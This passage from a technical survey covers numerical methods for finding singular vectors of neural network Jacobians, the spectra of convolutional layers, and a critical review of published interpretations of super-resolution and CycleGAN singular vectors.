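The factor is 13.5 when neighbouring singular values have a ratio of 0.9, and more than 100 when the ratio is 0.99. The power method has a better proven bound, in which the factor is 8 regardless of the gaps, although the gaps still affect the size of the initial errors. From the first vector to the tenth, this bound still allows errors to grow by a factor of 8⁹, or about 134 million.

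These are worst cases, and they apply to subtracting σ²vvᵀ from FᵀF, which matches the deflation of F only when the pairs are exact. They still suggest using more computing time on the early vectors. Errors in the power method shrink exponentially with the number of steps, so a moderate number of extra steps on those vectors can offset a large growth factor.

In experiments on a 100-by-100 matrix with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, Liao and colleagues found that the error in each computed eigenvector lay mainly along the eigenvectors ranked near it. A badly computed seventh pattern is therefore likely to contain some of the sixth and the eighth. They also grouped images of handwritten digits using eigenvectors found by deflation, and the groups matched the digits better when they used more power steps.

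### Several vectors at once

Block iteration starts from several random images and sends them all through the round trip together. Without correction, they would all converge to v₁, so each round must make them orthogonal again. This is usually done with a QR factorisation, which keeps the direction of the first image and removes from each later image its components along the earlier ones.

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, recommend orthonormalizing the vectors after every multiplication by F and by Fᵀ, because otherwise rounding erases the weaker patterns. By their estimate, skipping this step in 32-bit arithmetic for ten round trips and one further multiplication destroys all information about singular values below roughly 45% of the largest.

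Their randomised SVD combines block iteration with a small exact decomposition. To find k pairs:

1. Draw 2k random images and multiply them by F.
2. Multiply the results by Fᵀ and then by F, once or twice, and make them orthonormal. Call the matrix of these images Q.
3. Compute the small matrix B = QᵀF, which has only 2k rows.
4. Decompose B with a standard routine. Its input singular vectors and gains are those of the approximation, and multiplying its output singular vectors by Q gives the output patterns.

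The fourth step separates patterns that the iteration has left mixed within the block. If σ₂/σ₁ is 0.99 and the eleventh singular value is half the first, a single vector needs about 229 iterations to separate v₁ from v₂. A block of ten followed by the small decomposition needs about four, because the number of iterations now depends on how fast components along directions outside the block shrink.

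For ten pairs with two extra round trips, the method uses 20 random images and six products for each, or 120 in all. The power method with deflation would use 440 if each pair took 22 steps. The 20 images can also go through the network as one batch, whereas the power method must finish each product before starting the next. Halko and colleagues found that 5 or 10 more images than wanted pairs are often enough, so doubling the number is generous.

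Their guarantee covers the approximation to F, not the individual patterns. With two extra round trips, ten wanted pairs and 196,608 pixel values, the expected error in spectral norm is at most 3.8σ₁₁. If the singular values fall so slowly that σ₁ is less than 3.8σ₁₁, replacing F by zero would satisfy the same bound. Halko and colleagues have found closely related bounds pessimistic, but slowly falling singular values still require more round trips or a larger block.

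Lanczos-type methods start from a single image and keep all the intermediate vectors that the power method would discard. They approximate the singular vectors by the best combinations of these vectors. When the gap Δ between σ₁² and σ₂² is small, the number of steps grows like 1/√Δ, compared with 1/Δ for the power method. De Sa and colleagues obtain the same rate with momentum, but their method requires a momentum parameter β, which Lanczos does not.

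Rounding errors in Lanczos destroy the orthogonality of the stored vectors, and unless the code restores it, the method may return the same pair twice. Halko and colleagues judge that methods of this kind are sometimes more accurate than randomised ones for the same amount of arithmetic, but less stable and harder to run in parallel.

For a network on a graphics card, a block method with a small final decomposition seems the best default. Deflation, however, lets one compute another pair after seeing the first few, which Liao and colleagues give as a reason to use it.

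### Forward passes only

Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, dispense with the backward pass. They study the denoisers inside image generators, which turn noise into a picture by removing it gradually, and approximate the product of the Jacobian J with a vector v by a finite difference:

Jv ≈ (f(x + δv) − f(x))/δ.

They start with ten random vectors, multiply each by J in this way with δ = 1, make the results orthogonal by QR, and repeat ten times. They take the lengths ‖Jv‖ of the final products as eigenvalue estimates. One input takes about 111 forward passes, which matters because they examine each model at 19 noise levels with 100 images per level. They then relate the size of the leading values to the quality of the generated images.

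The algorithm never multiplies by Jᵀ. Repeated multiplication by J alone leads to eigenvectors of J, which are singular vectors only in special cases. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (0, 1) has a leading input singular vector of about (0.53, 0.85), with a gain of 3.70. Repeated multiplication by this matrix leads instead to (1, 0), 58 degrees away, where the gain is 2. The QR step then makes the second vector (0, 1), which the matrix stretches to length 3.16. The algorithm would therefore report 2 and 3.16, while the singular values are 3.70 and 0.54 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.

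This cannot happen if J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, because its eigendecomposition and singular value decomposition then coincide. Symmetry alone is not enough, because a negative eigenvalue makes the vector change sign at every step, and two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign prevent it from converging.

An ideal denoiser's Jacobian is proportional to a covariance matrix, so it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Graikos and colleagues acknowledge that a trained denoiser's Jacobian has these properties only approximately, but they treat its eigenvalues as real and positive anyway. Forward passes alone can test part of this assumption. For random images a and b, aᵀ(Jb) should equal bᵀ(Ja), and aᵀ(Ja) should not be negative. The shortcut doesn't work for an upscaler, because its output is too large to feed back in.

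Leaving out Jᵀ also slows convergence, because each step shrinks the unwanted part by the ratio of the two eigenvalues rather than by the square of that ratio. With a ratio of 0.9, 35% of the unwanted part remains after ten steps. The average eigenvalues can still be fairly accurate, and when Graikos and colleagues repeated the analysis with 20 vectors and 20 iterations, it ranked the models in the same order. This result supports their comparison of models more than it supports the details of any one printed vector.

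The right step δ depends on the network. In the small ReLU network from the previous section, the input (1.51, 1.49) lies just beside the line where two units switch. Multiplying the network's matrix at this input by (0, 1) gives (0, 1). A finite difference with δ = 0.01 gives the same result, but δ = 1 gives (0.98, 1.98) because almost the whole step lies on the other side of the line, where the matrix is different.

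Very small steps also fail, because of rounding error. A pattern of length one spread evenly over 196,608 values has entries of about 0.002. A step of δ = 10⁻⁴ therefore changes each value by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, close to the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1. Running the calculation with δ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 shows whether the answer stays the same over some range of δ. An exact Jacobian-vector product doesn't require a step size.

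### Checking a computed pair

A computed pair should satisfy both singular relations, so its error can be measured by ‖Fv − σu‖/σ and ‖Fᵀu − σv‖/σ. Both are needed because if the last step of the code sets u = Fv/σ, the first error is zero however bad v is. For the upscaler stopped at (5, 4), the first error is zero and the second is 7%. The algorithm printed by Navarrete Michelini and colleagues ends half a step earlier, with v proportional to Fᵀu when the momentum is zero, so in that case only the first error measures how accurate the pattern is.

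If both errors are small, some exact singular value lies close to σ, but it may not be the largest. For example, when the upscaler's iteration starts at (1, −1), it returns the second pair with both errors zero. Running the algorithm again from new random images guards against this, and so does running the power method on what is left after deflation. If the power method finds a gain larger than the last one listed, a pair is missing from the list.

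Two runs agree if |vᵀv′| is near 1, where v and v′ are the corresponding vectors from each run. The absolute value is needed because reversing the signs of both u and v gives an equally valid pair. If the individual vectors differ but each is a linear combination of the other run's first few vectors, the algorithm has found the right set of directions but has not separated them.

Running the code on an operator with known singular values and vectors tests the code itself. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues analysed a bicubic upscaler partly for this purpose. For a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels enlarged fourfold in each direction, the upscaler's matrix has 4,096 rows and 256 columns, small enough for a standard routine to compute the full decomposition. Even without that decomposition, σ₁ must be at least 4 if the upscaler repeats edge pixels at the border, because a uniform image then keeps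 its pixel value and ends up with sixteen times as many pixels, which multiplies its Euclidean norm by 4.

However, a bicubic upscaler has no switches, so code that freezes them wrongly would still pass this test. Running both the frozen and real networks on the probe x₀ exposes many such errors, because their outputs must match exactly.

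## A single convolutional layer: waves whatever the kernel

If the borders of a single convolution wrap around, so that the first column of pixels follows the last, its singular vectors are Fourier waves, regular stripes that cover the whole image. We can write them down without running any algorithm. They are the same for every kernel, trained or random. Training changes only the gains and, in a layer with several channels, each wave's proportions across the channels. Waves in a singular vector are therefore not evidence of learning by themselves.

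### Why a convolution preserves waves

Consider a row of n pixels, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a kernel (a, b, c). The layer multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by a, the pixel itself by b and its right neighbour by c, and adds the results. Let the input be a wave that fits f whole periods into the row. Its value at pixel j is cos(jθ), where θ = 360° × f/n is the angle from one pixel to the next. The output at pixel j is

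a cos(jθ − θ) + b cos(jθ) + c cos(jθ + θ).

The three terms are waves of the same frequency, shifted relative to one another, so they add up to another wave of that frequency, g cos(jθ + φ). The gain g and the shift φ depend on the kernel and the frequency, but not on the pixel. The wrap-around makes this true at the border too, where one of the three terms would otherwise be missing.

Back-projection uses the mirrored kernel (c, b, a), which multiplies the wave by g again and shifts it back by φ. Applying F and then Fᵀ therefore returns the original wave multiplied by g², so the wave is an input singular vector with gain g. Its output singular vector is the same wave shifted by φ.

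Nothing in this argument depends on the values of a, b and c, and it works for longer kernels too. If we count the sine and the cosine of each frequency separately, a row of n pixels has exactly n such waves. They are all orthogonal, so they form a complete set. For a kernel with weight kₚ at offset p, the gain is

g(f) = |Σₚ kₚ e^(2πifp/n)|,

which is the magnitude of the kernel's Fourier transform at frequency f.

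A wave in an image has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, which together set the spacing and direction of its stripes. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives the result for a one-channel layer on an n by n pixel image. If we pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image, the singular values are the magnitudes of the n² entries of its two-dimensional Fourier transform. The underlying theorem comes from a 1989 textbook on image processing and does not involve training.

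### Two kernels on eight pixels

The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 blurs a row of pixels, and (1, 0, −1)/2 takes half the difference between a pixel's two neighbours. On a ring of eight pixels, θ is 45° times the frequency. The blur's gain is (1 + cos θ)/2, and the difference kernel's gain is |sin θ|. The last column of the table shows a kernel with arbitrary weights.

| Frequency | Number of waves | (1, 2, 1)/4 | (1, 0, −1)/2 | (0.3, −1.1, 0.7) |
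|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.854 | 0.707 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.170 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.146 | 0.707 | 1.829 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

All three kernels have the same eight waves, but in a different order. The leading pattern is uniform brightness for the blur, a wave that repeats every four pixels for the difference kernel, and alternating light and dark pixels for the arbitrary kernel. Someone who saw only the last pattern might call it a detector of fine texture, although the kernel was not trained.

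The kernels also differ in how they shift a wave. The blur leaves each wave in place, while the difference kernel shifts it by a quarter of a period, so (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1).

For a kernel with three weights, the squared gain g² at frequency θ has the form A + B cos θ + C cos 2θ, which varies slowly with frequency. A single small kernel therefore can't amplify one narrow band of frequencies and reject the frequencies next to it.

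Several gains in the table are equal. The sine and cosine of a frequency always share a gain, because a convolution scales a wave and a shifted copy of it by the same factor. The position of the stripes in a printed wave is therefore arbitrary. Sedghi and colleagues note that, except in rare cases, only half of a layer's singular values are distinct.

The difference kernel has a further coincidence. Frequencies 1 and 3 both have gain 0.707, which makes four waves with the same gain, and any blend of them is also a singular vector. Adding the two cosines and halving the result gives

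(1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0).

This is a pair of isolated pixels, one bright and one dark, and doesn't look like a wave. The kernel maps it to (0, ½, 0, ½, 0, −½, 0, −½), whose length is 0.707 times that of the input. Shifting the pair by one, two and three places gives three more such patterns, and the four are as valid a set as the sines and cosines.

In images, different waves often have the same gain. For example, a blur that treats rows and columns alike has the same gain for horizontal and vertical stripes of equal spacing. Adding the two patterns gives a grid of soft blobs, which is an equally valid singular vector.

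### Several channels

A layer with m input channels and m output channels contains m² kernels, one for each pair of input and output channels. At a given frequency, each kernel multiplies a wave by a gain and shifts it, and a single complex number can record both. For each frequency f, Sedghi and colleagues collect these numbers in an m × m matrix P(f). They prove that the singular values of all these matrices together are the singular values of the layer.

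Their proof also gives the singular vectors. If P(f) has an input singular vector y and an output singular vector x with gain σ, then the layer's input singular vector is a wave of frequency f in every channel, with each channel's strength and shift given by y. The layer's output singular vector has the same form, with strengths and shifts given by x, and the gain is again σ. An n by n image has n² frequencies with m pairs each, or mn² pairs in all.

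For example, a layer on eight pixels might blur its first input channel with (1, 2, 1)/4, apply (1, 0, −1)/2 to its second, and add the results. At each frequency the combined gain is the square root of the sum of the two squared gains, which gives 1, 1.108, 1.118, 0.722 and 0 for frequencies 0 to 4. The leading input pattern has frequency 2, and its wave is twice as strong in the second channel as in the first. The two waves are a quarter of a period apart because only the difference kernel shifts its wave. At frequency 0 the pattern uses only the first channel. If the two channels were colours, the patterns would be tinted stripes, and the weights would determine only the tint, the offset between the colours, and the gain.

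Sedghi and colleagues compute the singular values in two lines of code, one for the Fourier transforms and one for the small decompositions. If the layer has 16 channels and the image has 64 by 64 pixels, the full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, but the method decomposes only 4,096 matrices of size 16 by 16.

van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, get the same small matrices by adding up the kernel weights directly at each frequency, without a fast Fourier transform. For 256 by 256 pixels and 16 channels, they computed all 1,048,576 singular values in 2.30 seconds, compared with 2.51 seconds for the Fourier transform method. Their largest case, with 4.3 billion singular values, took 125 minutes instead of 181. Most of that saving came from a layout of the data in memory that suited the decomposition routine, rather than from the simpler transform.

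Training does affect the gains. Sedghi and colleagues computed them for the convolutional layers of a pre-trained ResNet classifier, except those with 1-by-1 kernels. The largest gains were in the layers closest to the input, and most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more.

In another experiment, Sedghi and colleagues changed the gains during training. They used a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The largest gain of each convolutional layer was between 2.5 and 2.8, and every 100 training steps they capped all gains at a fixed value. Capping keeps the waves and the channel mixes but usually spreads the kernel over the whole image. They therefore cut the kernel back to its original size, which alters the gains and mixes somewhat. A cap of 0.5 reduced the test error from 6.2% to 5.3%, and a cap of 0.1 raised it to 6.7%. The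 gains therefore affect what a network learns, at least in this one setting, even though the waves stay the same.

### Image size, zero padding and stride

The size of the image determines which frequencies fit into it. The blur's gain is (1 + cos θ)/2 at any size, but the frequencies are 45° apart with eight pixels and 1.4° apart with 256. With 256 pixels, the second-largest gain is 0.99985, so the power method would need about 15,000 round trips to shrink the second pattern's share to 1% of its initial value. Stopping much earlier gives a random blend of slow waves, which looks like a soft patch of light somewhere in the image.

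Most image networks use zero padding, which surrounds the image with black pixels, instead of wrapping the image around at its edges. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* that the Fourier result then no longer holds exactly.

For the blur on eight pixels, we can still write down the exact pairs. The patterns are sin(20° × qj), where j is the pixel number from 1 to 8 and q runs from 1 to 8. These are waves that reach zero just outside the image. Their gains are 0.970, 0.883, 0.750, 0.587, 0.413, 0.250, 0.117 and 0.030. These are all different, so with this padding a sine and its cosine no longer share a gain. For the difference kernel, the gains become 0.940, 0.766, 0.5 and 0.174, each occurring twice, so no gain occurs four times any more.

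The leading pattern of the padded blur is a single hump, bright in the middle and dark towards both ends. The black border causes this by dimming the output at the edges. The hump can be misread as a sign that the layer gives more weight to the centre of the image, although the kernel is the same at every position.

van Betteray and colleagues compared the two border conditions on layers with 16 input and 16 output channels. For images 4, 8 and 32 pixels wide, they computed all 256, 1,024 and 16,384 singular values, once from the Fourier formula and once from the full matrix with zero padding. The two sorted lists differed visibly for the small images, and the difference disappeared as the image grew. They show this as curves and give no error figures. The explanation is that fewer outputs touch the border. A 3-by-3 kernel reaches over the edge at 75% of the positions in a 4-by-4 image, at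 44% in an 8-by-8 image and at 12% in a 32-by-32 image.

Delattre and colleagues computed the largest gain of every convolutional layer in a pre-trained ResNet18, with wrap-around and with zero padding. In the first layer it was 15.91 either way. The largest absolute difference was in one of the last layers, where the image inside the network is smallest. The gain there was 17.60 with wrap-around and 17.5 with zero padding. In every layer, the two values were within about 0.7% of each other. In their tests on other layers, the gap widened with larger kernels and narrowed with larger images.

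Zero padding can't raise the largest gain by much. A zero-padded convolution gives the same output as adding a black margin to the image, applying a wrap-around convolution on this slightly larger canvas, and cropping the result back to the original size. Adding black pixels doesn't change the length of an image, and cropping can't increase it, so the largest gain with zero padding is at most the largest wrap-around gain on the larger canvas.

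Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, give a bound that uses only the original image size. For a single channel and a kernel k pixels wide, it is

σ₁(zero padding) ≤ (1/(1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ) × σ₁(wrap-around), with α = 2ᵗ⌊k/2⌋/n.

Here ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down, and t is the number of steps in the algorithm. With several channels, the bound replaces the largest gain at each frequency with a slightly larger quantity that approaches that gain as t grows. For a 3-by-3 kernel, an image 224 pixels wide and t = 5, the factor is 1.005. (The lemma behind the proof, as printed, seems to require twice this α, which would make the factor 1.011.) The bound limits the largest gain but does not describe the other gains or any of the vectors.

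Two operators can have nearly equal singular values but different singular vectors. On 256 pixels, the largest gain is 0.99996 for the padded blur and 1 for the wrap-around version. But the padded blur's leading pattern is still a hump across the whole row, while the wrap-around version's is uniform brightness. The angle between these two patterns is 19° on eight pixels and rises to 26° as the row gets longer.

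Stride also changes the patterns. A layer with stride 2 keeps only every second output pixel. When four of eight pixels remain, a wave of frequency 3 looks the same as one of frequency 1, an effect called aliasing, so the layer's input patterns combine the two. For the blur with stride 2, the leading pattern is still uniform brightness, with a gain of 0.707. The next two patterns mix frequencies 1 and 3 in the ratio 0.854 to 0.146, and each has a gain of 0.612.

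Those proportions are the blur's gains at the two frequencies. So with a stride, the kernel does affect the shape of the patterns, but only by mixing waves that the sampling makes indistinguishable. Many upscalers use the transpose of such a layer. Transposing swaps the input and output patterns, so in these upscalers the mixture appears in the output.

### The reshaped kernel gives patches instead

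A different decomposition of the same layer has a similar name. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) write each filter of a layer as one long row. A layer with d filters, each covering k by k pixels in c channels, becomes a matrix with d rows and ck² columns. Its input singular vectors are patches of k by k pixels in c channels, and its output singular vectors are lists of d numbers, one per output channel.

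Both decompositions reproduce the layer exactly. In the reshaped version, the layer takes the dot product of each image patch with each singular patch, scales the results by the singular values and mixes them into the output channels. For VGG-16's convolutional layers after the first, Praggastis and colleagues count 64 to 512 singular values per layer for the reshaped kernel and 1.6 to 6.4 million for the full matrix.

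The singular values of the reshaped kernel differ from the layer's gains on images. The blur has only one filter, so its reshaped matrix is the single row (1, 2, 1)/4. The only singular vector is the patch (1, 2, 1)/√6, and its singular value is the length of the row, 0.612, which is also the root mean square of the eight gains in the table. The blur's largest gain is 1. The difference kernel likewise has a singular value of 0.707 and a largest gain of 1.

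The layer's largest gain differs from the largest singular value of the reshaped kernel because patches overlap. A pixel belongs to up to k² patches, so its effects can add up or cancel across neighbouring outputs. With wrap-around borders, the gain is at least that singular value and at most k times it. For a 3-by-3 kernel, the singular value can therefore be as little as a third of the gain.

Praggastis and colleagues prefer the reshaped version because the layer applies the same weights at every position, so the full matrix repeats them thousands of times. The products between shifted copies of a filter, whose meaning they find unclear, determine the gain at each frequency. Two copies of (1, 2, 1)/4 one pixel apart have a positive product, so their responses to uniform brightness reinforce each other. Two copies of (1, 0, −1)/2 two pixels apart have a negative product, which helps cancel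 the response to uniform brightness.

Praggastis and colleagues also offer empirical support for using reshaped kernels. Other researchers had found that a statistic of the singular values of fully connected layers predicts a network's accuracy on test images. Praggastis and colleagues extended it to the convolutional layers of three families of classifiers, and it predicted accuracy much better when computed from reshaped kernels than from full matrices. This is a good reason to compare trained networks using reshaped kernels, but it isn't evidence about which images a layer amplifies.

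Sedghi and colleagues regularised a network by capping the singular values of the reshaped kernel. This gave the same best accuracy on CIFAR-10 as capping the true gains, even though the two sets of singular vectors have nothing in common. The best cap was 0.2 for the reshaped kernel and 0.5 for the true gains.

The patches show which local patterns a layer compares its input with. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, Praggastis and colleagues mapped where in an image each patch responded. One patch, with singular value 1.41, responded to black areas, most strongly just to the left of a white stroke.

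The patches are harder to read in deeper layers because the channels there are not colours. Praggastis and colleagues therefore generated images that strongly excite a given patch, and also looked for real images that do so. They warn that their generation method, which sums the response over all positions, can smear it across the picture. Trained classifiers may also be sensitive to particular Fourier waves, but measuring that requires running the whole network, which neither decomposition involves.

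### Eigenfilters of bilinear layers

Both decompositions of a single layer use only its weights. Once a network has ReLUs between its layers, its matrix also depends on the input image, which determines which ReLUs are on. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, avoid having to fix these on/off states by replacing each convolution and its ReLU with two convolutions whose outputs are multiplied pixel by pixel.

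If p is a patch of the input and u and v are the two filters of an output channel, that channel computes (u·p)(v·p), where the dot stands for multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up. Any such product can also be written as a weighted sum of squares,

λ₁(f₁·p)² + λ₂(f₂·p)² + …,

where the patterns f₁, f₂, … are orthogonal and have length one. Oozeer and colleagues call them eigenfilters. They are eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix made from u and v, and the weights λ are its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is not a gain in the earlier sense, because doubling the input quadruples the output.

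If u is the blur and v is the difference kernel, the eigenfilters are (0.789, 0.577, −0.211) and its mirror image (−0.211, 0.577, 0.789), with eigenvalues 0.217 and −0.217. The channel therefore measures whether a patch resembles the first pattern more than the second. Eigenfilters are small and local, like the patches of a reshaped kernel.

A single channel has at most two eigenfilters with non-zero eigenvalues, because its matrix comes from only two filters. To find richer structure, Oozeer and colleagues choose a direction that combines many channels and decompose the layer's output along it.

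They tested this on an agent they trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The bilinear version performed about as well as a similar network with ReLUs, and sometimes better. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to detect cheese at one particular position. The training set had 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without, and probes on the outputs of the residual blocks were about 99% accurate.

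A singular value decomposition separated the weights of such a probe into channel patterns and spatial patterns. The first component explained 30% of the variance, and it took 16 to reach 90%, so the cheese signal spanned more than one channel direction. Oozeer and colleagues decomposed the preceding bilinear layer along the first direction. The strongest positive eigenfilter responded most at the cheese but also to other features of the maze. The strongest negative one suppressed much of that other response, so together they acted as a cheese detector.

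The evidence that this layer detects the cheese is weaker. Probes on the outputs of the bilinear convolutions inside the residual blocks reached F₁ scores of only 0 to 69%, where F₁ accounts for both missed detections and false alarms. Each residual block also passes its input forward unchanged, and this path may have carried most of the information about the cheese.

Oozeer and colleagues then removed eigenfilters and let the agent run in 20 mazes. Without the last convolutional layer, it still found the cheese but took more steps. Keeping only two eigenfilters per channel in all convolutional layers restored its full performance, but this removes nothing, because a channel has at most two. Two other results are more informative. With one eigenfilter per channel, the agent still reached the cheese, after some wrong turns. In the final fully connected layer, one eigenvector for each possible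 action was enough for a success rate near 100%.

Computing eigenfilters requires no input image, but Oozeer and colleagues found it hard to understand them from the weights alone, and the inputs that excited them most were rarely informative. They recognised the cheese detector by comparing its responses to pairs of mazes with and without cheese. The method also requires training a bilinear network, so it can't explain an existing super-resolution network or denoiser built with ReLUs.

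## Super-resolution and image translation: what the pairs looked like

The strongest input patterns of EDSR (2017) were small patches of rapid oscillation, whereas the singular vectors of a single convolution are waves that span the whole image. Each patch was paired with an output pattern that resembled part of the photograph. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues took these pairs, and similar ones from CycleGAN (2017), as a sign that convolutional networks work with patterns like those in the visual cortex.

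### The filters of three upscalers

The super-resolution experiments used a bicubic upscaler, a four-layer network from a PyTorch tutorial, and EDSR, a far larger network. All three enlarge an image fourfold in each direction. The tutorial network uses PixelShuffle, which rearranges the values of several channels into a finer grid of pixels. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues computed every row and column of each matrix and built a browser demonstration that shows the two filters of each pixel as the user moves over the image.

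In all three upscalers, the filters were almost entirely zero except near their own pixel. The bicubic filters were the same everywhere. The PixelShuffle network's filters changed at edges and in textured areas, but did not clearly follow the shapes in the image. EDSR's filters did, tracing eyes, a nose and areas of texture. A user could guess the position in the photograph from the projective filter alone, which the paper compares to walking through the image with a flashlight. The paper proposes this as a simple check that a model has learned the geometry of images, but includes no count of how often users guessed correctly.

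### EDSR's strongest pairs

The input patterns that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues printed for EDSR look like the stimuli used in experiments on human contrast vision, such as Gabor patches, which are short sets of stripes that fade towards the edges. The output patterns are recognisable details such as an eye, a corner or a nose. For comparison, they mention the waves of a classic upscaler, which cover the whole image, and eigenfaces, the principal components of a collection of face photographs. Eigenfaces also become finer as their singular values fall, but each covers the whole face.

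The high frequencies may simply reflect the need to restore detail that shrinking the photograph weakened. A super-resolution network probably needs a high gain for fine patterns to do this, whether or not it has learned anything about eyes. Even the fixed kernel (−1, 6, −1)/4, which sharpens a row of pixels by exaggerating each pixel's difference from its neighbours, amplifies fine patterns most. On a ring of pixels, its gain is 1.5 − 0.5 cos θ, where θ is the angle the wave advances from one pixel to the next. The gain rises from 1 for uniform brightness to 2 for alternating light and dark pixels, so the kernel's leading pattern is the finest possible oscillation.

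It is unclear how EDSR's strong pairs differ from its weak ones, because Navarrete Michelini and colleagues describe the difference in two opposite ways. In the main text, they describe the strong output patterns as smooth and confined to a small area, and the weaker ones as finer and more extended. In the appendix on super-resolution, they write that patterns with larger singular values have higher frequencies and cover larger areas. In the appendix on CycleGAN, they repeat the first description as a similarity between the two networks. "Larger" singular values may be a slip for "smaller" ones, although a caption in the super-resolution appendix also connects the largest singular values with the objects with the largest receptive fields.

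Measuring how many pixels each pattern covers would have settled the question, but they report no such measurement. The quantity 1/Σvᵢ⁴ gives roughly this number for a pattern v scaled so that Σvᵢ² = 1. It is exactly 50 for a pattern spread evenly over 50 pixels.

### CycleGAN's distant pixels and window templates

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues examined three pre-trained CycleGAN models. Two turn photographs into paintings, one in the style of Van Gogh and the other in that of Japanese ukiyo-e prints. The third turns a photograph of a building's façade into a label map in which flat coloured boxes mark windows, doors and other parts.

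In most areas the filters were compact, as in EDSR, and where a model left the image nearly unchanged they shrank to little more than a single pixel. But CycleGAN's filters were generally wider, and many had a second strong area far from their own pixel. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues connect this with the size of the training images. The CycleGAN models were trained on whole images of 256 by 256 pixels, while super-resolution networks are usually trained on patches of around 48 by 48, which are too small for a network to learn to use distant parts of an image.

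In the ukiyo-e model, the receptive filter of an output pixel combined nearby input pixels with an area in the upper part of the photograph. For a given photograph, this area was the same for every output pixel. The paper calls this a "copy-move strategy", in which the network takes a texture from one place and spreads it over the picture.

A network can draw on one area of the input without copying its texture. To copy three neighbouring pixels a, b and c to another place, it needs three receptive filters, each picking out a different pixel. In the matrix, their weights lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. If every output pixel instead receives the same combination, such as (a + b + c)/3, they all get the same value, which can shift their brightness or colour but gives them no texture. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues describe both strong off-diagonals and a fixed source area, but they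 don't report whether the weights inside that area change from one output pixel to the next.

Instance normalisation is another possible explanation. If they differentiated through the standard deviation instead of holding it fixed, an area with extreme values would appear in every receptive filter, even if the network copied nothing from it.

In the façade model, a single input pixel, usually at a corner or an edge, could contribute to an entire window-shaped segment of the output. As the user moved over the image, windows appeared and disappeared in the projective filter, and no peak followed the current pixel. In the flat blue background, the model largely ignored the input or depended weakly on a wide area of it. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues conclude that the matrix works like a detection system that places templates. But the frozen matrix belongs to a photograph for which the model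 had already drawn those windows and set its switches accordingly. It shows which pixels feed into a window once the switches are fixed, but not which pixels made the model draw the window.

The table compares their descriptions of the singular vectors.

| | EDSR | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Input patterns | High-frequency oscillations | High-frequency oscillations |
| Area of the strongest pairs | Small | Larger |
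| Objects in one output pattern | Usually one | Several |
| Content of the output patterns | Curves and edges | Colour and texture, or window boxes |
| Residual | Small | Larger |

In the ukiyo-e model, the sixth output pattern showed a new texture in an area that was empty in the photograph. The sixth output pattern of the façade model showed a window.

They suggest that several objects appear in one CycleGAN pattern because the matrix connects distant pixels. But a power method that stopped too early could return a blend of several singular vectors, which would look the same. They don't report the number of steps or an error for any pair, so this is hard to rule out.

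### A wavelet-type basis

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues' first general conclusion is that both networks use a basis similar to wavelets. They base this on the patterns being localised (each occupies a small area), oriented (its stripes run in a particular direction) and bandpass (it contains a limited range of frequencies).

The algorithm computed the patterns and their gains, but the three properties are a visual judgement about a few patterns from a few photographs. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues did not fit Gabor functions to the patterns or measure their range of frequencies or directions. They also did not compare the patterns with those from an untrained copy of EDSR, which would help show how much of their appearance depends on learning.

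The pictures also don't justify the word "basis". A wavelet basis uses the same shifted and rescaled copies of a few fixed shapes for every image. EDSR's patterns are specific to one photograph, and nobody has shown that they are copies of a few shapes. They are orthogonal, but the singular value decomposition guarantees that for any matrix.

The contrast with the classic upscaler is better supported. If EDSR applied the same filter everywhere, we would expect whole-image waves. The localised patterns fit the other evidence that its filter varies across the image.

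### The comparison with visual cortex

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented patterns of light and dark. Olshausen and Field found in 1996 that such patterns emerge from a code that represents natural images with as few active elements as possible. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues cite this result and conclude, because their singular vectors resemble these patterns, that convolutional networks use a basis "similar to the human visual system". They did not compare the singular vectors with recordings from cells.

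A cell's receptive field describes how its response depends on each point of the image, so its closest counterpart in the matrix is a row, the receptive filter of one output pixel. A singular vector combines many rows. The paper also compares EDSR's output patterns, the eyes and corners, to receptive fields, although the input patterns are the ones that look like Gabor patches. The input patterns therefore resemble stimuli that experimenters choose, which is a weaker link to the brain than resembling what cells do.

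A recent model of the visual cortex keeps the two kinds of pattern apart. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, a group that includes Olshausen, trained a network to remove noise by describing an image as a sum of elements from a learned dictionary. The dictionary elements came out looking like Gabor patches, and they stay the same for every image. The Jacobian of the model has the form

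J = ΦJ_zΦᵀ,

where the columns of Φ are the dictionary elements and J_z describes how the active elements influence one another for a particular image. Every output pattern of J with non-zero gain is therefore a mixture of dictionary elements, and the mixture depends on the image.

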